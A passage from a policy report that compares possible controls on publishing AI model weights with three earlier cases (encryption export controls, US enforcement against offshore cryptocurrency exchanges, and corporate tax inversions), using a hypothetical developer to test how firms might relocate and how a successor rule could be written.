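Three Americans challenged the controls in court as a restriction on speech. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook that contained encryption source code and a floppy disk with the same code. Officials said he could export the book but the disk was a "defense article". A federal judge in Washington, DC, ruled for the government in 1996. The appeals court sent the case back the next year because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

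The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, on the internet. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), a federal judge in San Francisco held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. That September the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

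Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued for the right to post encryption programs on his course website and lost in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that the government might still justify a control on national-security grounds, and it sent the case back to the lower court. No court of last resort ever decided whether the encryption controls were constitutional. The rulings depended on people being able to read source code, so Rozenshtein and others doubt that they extend to model weights.

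### The change of January 2000

The US government had already begun to relax its export controls. In December 1998 it let American companies send encryption of any strength to their own foreign subsidiaries, and allowed exports to banks, insurers and health organisations in 44 countries. On 16 September 1999 it announced a much broader relaxation, which took effect on 14 January 2000. Anyone could now export publicly available source code by telling the Bureau of Export Administration where it was on the internet, and could help foreigners who worked with it. Companies could sell most commercial products after a review. The government still required reports on exports, and could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Mozilla, which developed the open-source version of the Netscape browser, was among the projects that then released encryption code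 from the United States.

Foreign supply probably helped loosen the controls, but it can't explain the timing by itself. Hoffman's team had been counting foreign products since 1993, and the controls lasted another six years. By 1999 the government had also lost the first round of the Bernstein appeal, online shopping was growing fast, and a Senate committee had approved a bill to loosen the controls. The terms of the new rule suggest more than one cause. Free export of source code gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they had sued for, while easier treatment of commercial products addressed the companies' complaint about foreign rivals. American companies' own offshore arrangements were few and small, and probably mattered mainly as examples for lobbyists. On the day of Sun's announcement, CCIA, a computer industry association, called it proof that the policy was unworkable.

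Some opponents of the export controls doubted that the government's concessions would last. Spencer (2000), a FreeS/WAN developer, said the project would keep refusing American code because an official could reverse the concessions "with one stroke of a bureaucrat's pen". Gilmore complained that the government had avoided any binding precedent, but Choate (2001) replied in *FreeSWAN & US export controls* that the rulings on source code gave opponents leverage they had lacked. Spencer's fear was reasonable, but the government has not brought the old controls back. In 2008 it removed the separate ban on technical assistance, reasoning that its ordinary controls on technology already covered such help (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Encryption Simplification*, 2008).

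### What carries over to model weights

The encryption companies could work abroad because writing the software took few people and little money. Two Australians wrote SSLeay, and C2Net ran its business with about 14 people. Most of the algorithms were public, so a competent foreign team could write a strong product without seeing an American one. A frontier AI training run, by contrast, costs more than $100 million in computing alone, and an AI company that sets up a foreign subsidiary still has to obtain the chips.

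Suppose the Commerce Department offered Alder, the San Francisco developer in the earlier examples, the terms that RSA accepted. Its Irish subsidiary could then publish a model if no American staff or technology had gone into making it. RSA met that condition by hiring two people who had already written the software. Alder would have to finance a new laboratory that hired new researchers and developed its own methods, and wait for it to catch up with the parent company.

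The condition would also be stricter for a model. Young and Hudson presumably wrote SSLeay on computers with American chips, but nobody at Commerce seems to have considered it American software for that reason. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, applied American controls to some weights because they were trained on listed chips. If BIS restored that rule and extended it to open weights, Alder's subsidiary would also need chips from outside the American supply chain.

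Sun's experience may also be a better guide than C2Net's to how a frontier developer would behave, because a frontier developer and its suppliers have large businesses at home. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US government, so they too would have reason to go along with its wishes, regardless of what Alder's lawyers told them.

Published model weights would spread at least as easily as encryption software did. PGP reached a Dutch server in electronic form before the volunteers had finished scanning the books. The controls on encryption did slow the spread of strong encryption by keeping it out of the mass-market software that most people used. A customer abroad who bought an American browser got 40-bit encryption unless they looked for something better. Controls on weights might similarly keep frontier models away from casual users but do little to stop determined users once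 anybody had published the weights.

The parallel is also closer for models below the frontier. C2Net and RSA started from free Australian code, and a small team abroad can fine-tune an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of its original training cost. An American company could pay a foreign partner to adapt one of Alibaba's models and publish the result, much as RSA paid Young and Hudson. A control meant to stop this would draw the same complaint about foreign availability that the encryption companies made. The complaint is weaker at the frontier for now, because the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese developers that still rely heavily on American chips, whereas by 1999 a buyer could get encryption software from 35 countries.

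## Offshore cryptocurrency exchanges and US enforcement

Many cryptocurrency exchanges set up their companies abroad from the start and found American customers over the internet, whereas the American encryption companies kept their headquarters at home and arranged for a single product to come from abroad. These exchanges are websites where people trade bitcoin and other digital coins, and they make much of their money from trading fees. Between 2020 and 2025, US authorities brought charges over five large ones: BitMEX, FTX, Binance, KuCoin and OKX. All five had foreign parent companies, and in four of the cases the government based its authority mainly on the exchange's American customers.

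### Why exchanges chose the Seychelles, Malta or nowhere

BitMEX, KuCoin and OKX all incorporated in the Seychelles, a small island state in the Indian Ocean. In *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that BitMEX's founders expected lighter regulation there and thought they could still serve Americans without verifying customers' identities. One founder, Arthur Hayes, allegedly bragged in 2019 that bribing the local authorities cost just "a coconut". Companies incorporated in the Seychelles could still operate elsewhere. OKX ran its exchange from offices in Singapore, China and the United States, among other places, according to its charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aux Cayes Fintech Co. Ltd* (2025).

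Malta and the Bahamas had laws written for the cryptocurrency industry. A licence from a recognised regulator can help an exchange open bank accounts and reassure customers, but registration alone in the Seychelles does not. Binance announced in 2018 that it was moving to Malta, but in 2020 the Maltese regulator said it had never authorised the company. FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the country passed a law on digital-asset businesses.

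Binance ended up with no declared headquarters. It began in China in 2017 and left when the Chinese government banned exchanges that year. Japan's regulator then warned it for operating without registration. Its holding company was in the Cayman Islands. If a company won't say where it is based, no regulator has an obvious duty to supervise it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, alleged in 2023 that Binance had kept its location vague on purpose.

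### What US law required of a foreign exchange

Under US law, a business that transmits money or cryptocurrency "wholly or in substantial part" within the United States must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network within 180 days of being established. It must also verify its customers' identities, report suspicious transactions, appoint a compliance officer and submit to independent reviews. These requirements come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress wrote to prevent money laundering.

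Manatt's *Federal Prosecution Cautions Crypto Industry on State Money Transmitter Laws* points out that the charge against OKX also relied on state licensing law. An exchange that offers futures to Americans must also register with the CFTC, and US sanctions forbid Americans to trade with people in Iran.

An exchange in the Seychelles with no American users would have had none of these obligations to the US government, so each company could have lawfully avoided the rules by turning Americans away. When Binance pleaded guilty, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said, "if you serve U.S. customers, you must obey U.S. law". Binance and OKX both announced that they would exclude Americans, but then helped some of them stay.

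### BitMEX

Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed founded BitMEX in about 2014. The exchange let customers bet on the future price of bitcoin with borrowed money. Prosecutors said Hayes lived in Buffalo, New York, and Hong Kong, Delo in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, and Reed in Massachusetts. Gregory Dwyer, their first employee, lived in Australia and Bermuda.

On 1 October 2020 prosecutors in New York announced an indictment of the four men for violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to violate it. They alleged that the defendants had known by September 2015 that BitMEX had to check identities if it served Americans, and that its nominal ban on US traders was easy to override. They argued that serving US customers made BitMEX a futures commission merchant, a type of broker with duties under the act (The National Law Review). The same day, the CFTC (2020) sued five BitMEX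 companies and the three founders for running an unregistered trading platform. Its complaint attributed much of BitMEX's trading volume and profit to American markets and customers, as quoted in Money Laundering News' *Incorporating in the Seychelles but Allegedly Operating in the U.S. Spells Trouble* (2020).

Police arrested Reed in Massachusetts that morning. The other three were abroad, but Hayes and Delo surrendered the following spring. In August 2021 the five companies agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025) reports that the three founders pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to forfeit $10 million each.

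The charges carried up to five years in prison per count, but nobody from BitMEX went to prison. Hayes got two years' probation, including six months of home confinement. Delo got 30 months' probation, Reed got 18 months, and Dwyer got a year and a $150,000 fine. In January 2025 a judge fined the parent company, HDR Global Trading, another $100 million. The president pardoned all four men and the company on 27 March 2025, ten weeks after the company's fine, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists their sentences in *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*.

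### Binance

Binance launched in 2017 and quickly became the world's largest exchange, with more customers in the United States than in any other country. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them, Binance.US. But it wanted to keep its biggest American traders, because their orders made it easier for everyone else to find a buyer or seller. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, executives planned to help these traders open new accounts in the name of offshore companies. Employees phoned some of them and encouraged them to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States.

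American users traded trillions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency on the main exchange between August 2017 and October 2022, and Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from them. Prosecutors brought a second charge, under IEEPA, because Binance knew that its automatic matching of buyers with sellers would pair some Americans with people in sanctioned countries. Between January 2018 and May 2022, Americans and residents of Iran made over $898 million in trades with one another, which violated sanctions.

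The CFTC sued Binance in March 2023. That November the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times its profit from US users. It also accepted three years of oversight by an independent monitor and five years of separate Treasury monitoring, and promised a "complete exit from the United States" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Largest crypto exchange Binance fined $4 billion, CEO pleads guilty* (2023)).

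Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. He is a Canadian citizen who was living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to enter his plea. Bloomberg's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* describes the settlement as "designed to keep the company operating". Zhao owned the company, so he had a lot to gain from that. He resigned as chief executive, paid a $50 million fine and spent four months in prison. Trump pardoned him on 21 October 2025.

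The United States had no treaty right to demand Zhao's extradition from the country where he lived. He chose to travel to Seattle because his business needed a settlement. An AI founder abroad who had already published a model and didn't need American customers or suppliers would have less reason to come.

### FTX and extradition

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX in 2019, was running it from the Bahamas when it collapsed in November 2022. Bahamian police arrested him on 12 December at the request of the United States. He agreed to extradition and was flown to New York on 21 December. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud for stealing at least $10 billion from customers and investors, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

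This is a much longer sentence than anyone got in the licensing cases, but fraud is a crime almost everywhere, and extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that both countries treat as a serious crime. A developer that moves to publish weights will presumably choose a country where publishing them is legal. Suppose the US government asked Ireland to extradite the chief executive of Alder, the San Francisco developer in the earlier examples, over a model the company had trained and published in Dublin. An Irish court would have good reason to refuse. The request would be stronger if she had first taken the weights out of Texas without a required licence, because Ireland also has export controls.

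### KuCoin and OKX

Prosecutors indicted KuCoin and two of its founders, Chun Gan and Ke Tang, in March 2024. The exchange had about 1.5 million registered users in the United States and had earned at least $184.5 million in fees from them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*, the Seychelles company behind KuCoin pleaded guilty in January 2025 and agreed to pay more than $297 million. KuCoin had to leave the US market for at least two years, and Gan and Tang had to give up any role in running the exchange. Each man forfeited about $2.7 million, and prosecutors deferred the charges against them for two years.

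OKX had officially barred Americans since 2017. It blocked customers whose internet address was in the United States, but they could get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location and can cost less than $5 a month. OKX also took orders from brokers who didn't have to identify their clients. In April 2023, an employee advised an American to "put a random country" on the identity form. OKX could hardly have thought its ban was working, because the company that sent login codes to its customers billed it every month for tens of thousands of messages to the United States.

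OKX's American customers included large institutions, one of which traded about $1.2 trillion there between 2019 and 2023. The exchange, a Seychelles company, pleaded guilty on 24 February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. It must also retain an outside consultant until February 2027 to advise on keeping Americans off the exchange.

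Binance and OKX both had sister companies that served Americans openly, and OKX's sister company, OKCoin, was registered with the Treasury. Prosecutors charged the offshore exchanges anyway, so Alder could not expect to be protected by having an American company follow the rules while an Irish one published the weights.

### The years before a charge

The US government took much longer to bring these cases than it took to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

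| Exchange | Start of business | First US charge or lawsuit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | 2014 | October 2020 | About 6 years |
| Binance | July 2017 | March 2023 (civil), November 2023 (criminal) | 5 years 8 months to the civil case |
| FTX | May 2019 | December 2022 | About 3½ years |
| KuCoin | September 2017 | March 2024 | 6½ years |
| OKX | 2017 | February 2025 | More than 7 years |

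Secrecy only partly explains the delay. People had posted on social media since OKX's founding that Americans could use it through a VPN, and one customer published a video explaining how. But a prosecutor has to prove what the managers of a foreign company knew, and much of the evidence is in their private messages. Binance was slow to hand over some evidence, including recordings of meetings in which executives discussed US legal requirements.

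A case about published weights might go faster, because the upload is public and investigators would usually know who had trained the model. Prosecutors can also move within weeks once the damage is plain, as they did with FTX. But a late case does far less good against a published model than against an exchange. When the government finally charged Binance, it could still stop the ongoing illegal trading. If it charged Alder six years after an upload, newer models would have overtaken the published one, and people would already have used it for whatever harm it made possible. The penalty could deter other developers, but it would come too late to prevent that harm.

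### What enforcement achieved

KuCoin paid penalties of about 1.6 times what it had earned in fees from Americans, and Binance paid $4.3 billion. These penalties make it doubtful that serving Americans illegally was worth it in the end, though American customers also helped the companies build their worldwide businesses. Attorney General Merrick Garland said Binance had become the largest exchange "in part because of the crimes it committed".

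The exchanges also began to check identities. Binance introduced mandatory checks for all users in August 2021, but let existing customers trade without them until May 2022. KuCoin made checks mandatory for active customers in August 2023, and OKX extended them to existing customers that September. Both companies acted before they were charged themselves but after the CFTC sued Binance. This timing fits the idea that the earlier cases frightened other exchanges, though regulators elsewhere were pressing for the same checks.

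The punishments for individuals were light. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against seven founders and executives of BitMEX, Binance and KuCoin, and only Zhao went to prison. Alder's managers would in theory face harsher punishment, because a wilful violation of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison. That threat would deter people who live in the United States or want to return. Someone who had settled abroad permanently would have to avoid countries that might extradite them.

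After its promised exit from the United States, Binance was still the world's largest exchange in November 2026, according to *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026). So a company can lose its largest national market and still lead its industry, at least if it was already the leader.

OKX, by contrast, returned to the United States. In April 2025, two months after its guilty plea, it opened an exchange for Americans with a regional headquarters in San Jose, California. That January, it had obtained a Maltese licence that let it serve the whole European Union.

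Binance has been less successful in Europe. It now has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, but the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation required it to have a licence from a member state to keep serving EU customers after June 2026. Europe Sun's *Binance set to lose approval to serve EU customers* reported that its application in Greece was heading for rejection. On 25 June, Binance announced that it would suspend services in several EU countries from the following week (AFP's *Binance to suspend crypto services in several EU countries* (2026)). The EU didn't have to prove a crime or find the founder. But Binance complied because it wanted to keep doing business in Europe, and a developer that only wants to upload a file would not have that incentive.

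### The change of US policy since 2025

The second Trump administration treated many of these prosecutions as a mistake. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that Zhao had been a target of the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency", as quoted in Business Recorder's *Trump pardons convicted Binance founder Zhao* (2025). In April 2025 the Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team, and in May the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, dropped its lawsuit against Binance.

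Semafor's *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder* (2025) reports that Zhao's pardon followed extensive lobbying by him and Binance, and that the company had boosted the Trump family's cryptocurrency interests by billions of dollars. The pardon is therefore weak evidence of what an AI founder who had nothing similar to offer could expect.

A pardon also covers only past offences. In September 2026 a source told Reuters that federal prosecutors were investigating Binance again, over trading that may have violated sanctions on Iran (The Jerusalem Post's *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*). Binance says it has zero tolerance for such violations. According to the Chinese site FintecDaily, prosecutors had not charged the company or its employees by October, and were reviewing whether it had kept to the 2023 settlement. Binance was still under its court-ordered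 monitor when the investigation became public (Daodu's 2026 *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*). The monitor gave the government continuing leverage over the company, which the founder's conviction did not.

These reversals make punishment harder to predict. A founder who breaks controls on model weights under one president might hope for a pardon from the next, but a founder who relies on a friendly administration could face charges after an election.

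### Why a free download is harder to reach

An exchange has to keep taking its customers' money, matching their trades and paying them out, and it needs banks if it wants to handle dollars. Each of these dealings gives a government evidence and something it can cut off. However, a developer that publishes weights for free needs no account, payment or further contact with the people who download them.

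US financial law protects the US financial system, so an exchange that really excluded Americans would have satisfied it. A weight control, by contrast, is meant mainly to keep a model away from dangerous users, many of them abroad. If Alder blocked downloads from the United States, that would not stop the users abroad, and the OKX case shows how easily Americans could get round the block. The US government would instead have to use Alder's American customers as leverage, by barring it from selling anything in the United States if it published the weights anywhere.

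That leverage depends on how Alder pays for its next model. Giving the weights away makes it harder to earn the money for a frontier training run, since other companies can run the same model and undercut Alder's price. Alder might then depend heavily on selling hosted access and support to large businesses. If many of those customers were American, as many of Anthropic's are, losing the US market could cost Alder the revenue for its next training run.

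But an AI developer can operate without American customers. Alibaba publishes weights and has a large business in China. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early models, and a foreign government could also fund a developer it wanted to attract. Donors have lent chips to Marin, the open project that began at Stanford. Most of these arrangements still require American chips.

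Customer pressure therefore works best against a developer that wants to keep publishing frontier models and selling services around them, because that developer could lose its American income after the first release and fall behind before the third. The pressure works badly against a company about to fail, or a group with a rich sponsor, if it wants to publish only once.

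## Corporate tax inversions and the rules against them

In a corporate inversion, an established American company puts itself under a new foreign parent for tax purposes, while its shareholders keep control and most of its business stays where it was. Alder's lawyers used this kind of arrangement when they set up the holding company in Dublin. The cryptocurrency exchanges, by contrast, put their parent companies offshore and then looked for American customers. American companies have used inversions since the 1980s, and the US government has written several rounds of rules to stop them.

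### What an inversion saved

Before the 2017 tax reform, a company with an American parent owed US tax on its worldwide profits, though it could usually put off the tax on foreign profits until it brought them home. A company with a foreign parent generally owed US tax only on what it earned in the United States. The tax code treats a company as American or foreign according to where its parent is incorporated, so replacing an American parent with a foreign one could change the tax bill even if the company stayed otherwise the same.

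The new parent also made it easier to shift American profits abroad. It could lend money to the US business, which then deducted the interest from its taxable profit. In an example from the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), a company saves $10 million in tax by moving $50 million of profit from the United States, where the rate was 35 percent, to a country with a 15 percent rate.

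Congress's budget analysts also measured how inversion changed the taxes of 26 companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 and made a profit both before and after. On average, tax fell from 29 percent of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18 percent in the year after, a saving of about $45 million per company. The results varied widely, and seven of the 26 had a higher tax expense than the analysts would have expected without the inversion. The analysts excluded another 26 companies, mostly because they had made losses, and those companies probably saved less.

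When a company inverted, its shareholders usually had to pay tax as if they had sold their shares. Some investors in Medtronic, a medical device maker, sued over this. Since 2002, the law has also barred the Department of Homeland Security from giving contracts to inverted companies.

### From Houston to Bermuda

McDermott, a Texas engineering and construction company, made the first known inversion when it moved its tax residence to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. The Congressional Budget Office dates the move to 1983, though another list of inversions starts in 1982.

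No other company is known to have followed until 1994, and inversions became common only between 1999 and 2002. Ingersoll-Rand, Tyco and Foster Wheeler were among the better-known companies to invert in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Many of the new parent companies were in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax. A company would set up a subsidiary there, and the subsidiary would then acquire the company through a series of transactions. Tax lawyers call this a "naked" inversion because the company changes its legal home without merging with another company.

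Congress responded in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The act added section 7874, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, to the tax code and applied it to inversions completed after 4 March 2003.

### The ownership tests

Section 7874 sets a test based on how much of the new foreign parent belongs to the old American company's owners. Alder's Dublin holding company would fail it because its shareholders are the same people as before, so it would still be an American company for tax purposes.

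To get a different result, Alder has to merge with a real foreign company whose owners get a share of the combined business. If Alder is worth $100 billion and its shareholders are to own a fraction *s* of the combined business, the foreign company must be worth 100 × (1 − *s*)/*s* billion dollars.

| Share held by Alder's old shareholders | Value of the Irish partner | Tax status of the new parent |
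|---|---|---|
| 85% | $18 billion | American |
| 70% | $43 billion | Foreign, with penalties |
| 55% | $82 billion | Foreign, without penalties |

With its old shareholders holding 85 percent of the new parent, Alder gets no tax benefit from the merger. When the old shareholders hold at least 80 percent, the new parent counts as a domestic corporation "for all purposes" of the tax code, according to the Treasury's explanation of its 2018 rules, reproduced in Tax Notes.

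At 70 percent, the new parent counts as foreign, but the law takes away some of the benefit. For ten years, Alder could not use credits or losses to reduce the tax on gains from moving assets into the new group. Its directors and officers would owe a special tax on their stock-based pay, which Congress set at 15 percent in 2004 and raised to 20 percent in 2017. These penalties would matter little to a company that had few such gains and was willing to compensate its directors and officers for the tax.

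If Alder's old shareholders own 55 percent of the combined company, the merger falls below the 60 percent threshold and the law does not treat it as an inversion. But those shareholders would still control the company, and Alder's engineers could keep working in San Francisco.

The law exempts a company that does substantial business in its new home country. Since 2012, this has meant that at least a quarter of the group's employees, payroll, tangible assets and income must be there. If Alder's 800 engineers were its whole staff, it would need 200 people in Ireland, and it would also have to earn a quarter of its income there. A developer that sells mainly to American businesses would find the income requirement much harder to meet than the staffing one.

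### How companies adapted

After 2004, naked inversions to Bermuda were no longer worthwhile, but companies soon found other routes. The insurance broker Aon and the drilling companies Ensco and Rowan moved their legal homes to Britain under the exception for companies with substantial business in the new country. The Treasury had at one point required only 10 percent of a company's business to be there, according to *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, a report for Congress (Marples and Gravelle 2021). The Treasury raised the figure to 25 percent in 2012, which nearly closed this route.

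Companies then turned to mergers. In 2012 Eaton, an American industrial manufacturer, agreed to buy Cooper, a company incorporated in Ireland, and to put the combined business under an Irish parent. Eaton's shareholders expected to own 73 percent of it. Cooper had itself been an American company that inverted before 2004. Actavis, a drug company, made a similar deal with an Irish partner in 2013, and its shareholders received 77 percent. Both deals fell between the two thresholds, so the companies accepted the penalties. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that tax as a share of earnings fell by an average of 15 percentage points for companies that inverted before the 2004 law, but by only six points for those that inverted afterwards.

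The companies that planned to invert in 2014 were much larger. Ten of them, with combined assets of about $300 billion, had announced plans by September, when the Treasury issued a notice restricting the practice. The notice made it harder for inverted companies to use their untaxed foreign profits. It also stopped companies from manipulating the ownership test by filling the foreign partner with cash or shrinking the American company with a large dividend just before the merger.

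Only four of the ten companies completed their inversions. Foreign companies bought three of the other six, which had a similar effect on their taxes. The Congressional Budget Office points out that a foreign takeover is more likely than an inversion to move real business out of the country. The Treasury's pressure may therefore have led some companies to move real business abroad instead of only their tax residence, though three cases are too few to be sure.

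In November 2015 the American drug company Pfizer announced a merger with Allergan, which was incorporated in Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders would own 56 percent of the combined company, just under the 60 percent threshold. Allergan was large enough for this partly because it had bought several American companies in the previous few years. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury announced that, when calculating ownership, it would ignore any stock a foreign company had issued to buy American companies during the previous three years. Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, calculated that this raised the Pfizer shareholders' share to about 70 percent. Pfizer dropped the merger on 6 April.

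The Congressional Budget Office counted 60 inversions between 1983 and 2015, or 73 including those that followed a bankruptcy or a private-equity takeover. Companies completed at least six more in 2016. Even in the drug industry, where inversions were most common, the nine companies that completed one held only 3 percent of the industry's assets.

The tax reform of December 2017 cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and added penalties for inverting. A company that inverted within ten years would owe 35 percent on its old untaxed foreign profits instead of the reduced rates the reform offered. *Recalling Inversions*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favoured the reform, found no report of a major inversion since. *A Competitive U.S. Tax System Supports Business Investment in America* (2025), a newsletter defending the lower rate, counts 27 major inversions in the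 five years before the reform and none after it.

The tax cut probably explains only part of the drop in inversions. Marples and Gravelle find signs that the Treasury's 2016 rules had already discouraged most tax-driven inversions. The counts also leave out mergers in which the American owners keep less than 60 percent of the combined company. International Tax Review's *US companies seek inversions despite GILTI rules* describes such mergers as still possible after the reform. *Legislation to Block Corporate Inversions Is Still Needed* (Wamhoff 2019) argued that Congress had not solved the problem.

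Companies can also avoid tax without changing their legal home. Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2026), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting*, find that the share of profits that American companies booked abroad fell by 1 to 5 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, but about half of those foreign profits were still in tax havens. So the end of inversions didn't mean that companies had stopped moving profits out of reach of US tax.

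### Whether managers, staff and research followed

In the early inversions, companies moved little besides their legal address. Marples and Gravelle report that these companies typically kept their headquarters in the United States and did not systematically shift jobs or investment abroad.

Marian (2015), in *Home-Country Effects of Corporate Inversions*, studied five companies that changed their tax residence, only one of which left the United States. Two British companies, the drug maker Shire and the building-materials supplier Wolseley, moved mainly to save tax. Their managers made what he calls a "virtual" move, which could mean little more than holding board meetings outside Britain. Nobel Biocare, a Swedish maker of dental implants, moved managers to Switzerland, but it already had a Swiss chief executive and an important market there. News Corporation and the coffee chain Tim Hortons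 were already run from the countries they moved to. Marian concludes that managers move for business reasons, and that a lower tax bill is rarely enough. Ensco fits this pattern, since it planned to send most of its senior executives to England, where it already had a large business.

Rao (2015), in *Corporate Inversions and Economic Performance*, compared inverted companies with similar ones that had not inverted, and found that the inverted companies later had a larger share of their employees and investment abroad. A merger partner's existing foreign staff can't explain all of this difference, because the share was higher two or more years after the inversion than in the first year. Rao's method can't show whether inverting encouraged the shift or whether companies that already planned to expand abroad were more likely to invert.

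Evidence about research is thinner. *Tax Inversions* (Manning, Sciacca and Alford, 2016) found no general sign that inversions led to job losses or lower investment. But Pfizer paid for the study while it was trying to merge with Allergan, and the data did not show which country a company's employees or investments were in. The study could therefore have missed an inverted drug company that closed a laboratory in New Jersey and opened one in Dublin without changing its total research budget. Marian saw no sign that Shire moved its other activities out of Britain, but Shire is only one company.

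An inversion changed how the United States taxed a company's foreign profits, but it did not free the company from US law in general. Cortes, Gomes and Gopalan note, for example, that US securities laws still fully protect investors in inverted companies.

### A successor rule for model weights

A control on model weights could treat a foreign company as American if it is an American developer under a new name. China's outbound-investment rules have included something similar since July 2026, a year after Manus moved to Singapore. The version that follows is extrapolated from section 7874 rather than taken from an existing proposal.

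An ownership test would be the easiest part to copy, but it would work poorly for AI developers because they sell so many new shares. Anthropic raised more than $210 billion in about nine months. If Alder moved under its Dublin parent and then sold $100 billion of new shares to foreign funds, its old shareholders would hold only half of the company, even without a merger. The rule would have to exclude shares sold for cash around the time of the move, much as the Treasury excludes cash that a company uses to enlarge its foreign partner. It should also count votes, since founders with special voting shares can keep control while owning very little.

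A staff test would be harder to avoid. The rule could treat a company as American if, for example, more than half of its researchers had worked for the same American developer within the past three years. This would cover Alder's Dublin parent and probably the merger at 55 percent. It would not cover a company that two former Alder engineers started with 40 people from outside Alder. Congress could lower the threshold, but the rule would then start to penalize ordinary job changes.

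Computing capacity could provide a third test. If Alder kept training in Texas, the government could already reach its computers there, so the test would be more useful if it also covered chips Alder had shipped abroad or cloud contracts the new company had taken over from the old one.

Companies have an incentive to stop just short of any fixed percentage, as Pfizer tried to do. Several bills in Congress, and President Biden's budget proposal for 2022, would have counted a merged company as American if its old American shareholders held more than 50 percent or if its managers ran it mainly from the United States. All three of Alder's mergers would have failed that test.

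Critics of tests that base tax residence on where a company is managed warn that companies would move their managers abroad. Marian doubts that many would, because such moves are expensive. He notes that companies have often left Britain, where moving board meetings could be enough to change tax residence. He sees no similar pattern of departures from France or Germany, whose courts look at where managers actually work. The countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that tests work better when a company can change its residence only by moving something it needs.

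### Where the comparison with tax fails

Tax on foreign profits depended on a company's legal residence, so companies gained by changing it and the government had to respond. Export law depends mostly on the technology and persons involved. Weights that Alder trained in Texas remain subject to US export rules in Dublin, whoever owns the company, so a successor rule would add little control over them. It would matter for a model that Alder trained from scratch in Ireland, which US export rules probably wouldn't cover today.

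The exception for substantial business would also have the wrong effect in a rule on model weights. Congress wanted to stop moves made only on paper, so it exempted companies that had a real business in their new country. But a real move is the bigger problem for a government trying to control weights. If Alder had a quarter of its researchers and computers in Ireland, it could more easily train and publish a model there than if it had only a registered address.

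Export law can also favour companies that count as American. The November 2026 rule on chips, for example, exempts companies headquartered in the US from its new licence requirement in Malaysia. If Congress copied the tax code and treated Alder's Irish parent as American for all purposes, the parent might qualify for that exemption. To prevent this, the law would have to impose an American company's duties on the parent while denying it such privileges.

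Enforcement would also be harder against an AI developer. Most inverted companies kept offices, subsidiaries and customers in the United States, so the tax authorities could still collect from them. A developer that had moved everything to Dublin could ignore a law that treated it as American unless it needed American chips, money or customers.

Timing would be the hardest problem. In 2004 Congress could deny tax benefits to companies that had inverted the year before, because they would owe tax every year. If Alder published its weights before a successor rule existed, a later law could not recall the copies, and the US Constitution would bar Congress from making the upload a crime retroactively.

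## How often regulation makes firms move

The cases of Manus, Binance and Pfizer are well known because something dramatic happened. Companies that complain about a new rule and then stay put rarely become case studies. To find out how often firms move, economists follow hundreds or thousands of them through a rule change and compare them with unaffected firms. They have done this for pollution limits, bank supervision, privacy law, income tax and work visas. Nobody has done it for controls on model weights, because no such control has lasted long enough.

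### Three things people call leaving

Suppose California passes a law that Alder, the San Francisco developer in the earlier examples, dislikes. Alder could close its headquarters and reopen in Dublin. It could stay in San Francisco while it or an investor funds the next laboratory in Dublin. Or, if it already has a Dublin office, it could move some work there without opening or closing any site.

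Lobbyists usually warn that companies will leave, but nearly all the statistics cover new investment or work that moves between offices. In those cases the headquarters and most of the staff stay, so the home government keeps most of its legal links to the company. Corporate inversions do change a company's legal home, but there were only about 60 in 33 years, and they usually moved little else.

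### Factories and pollution limits

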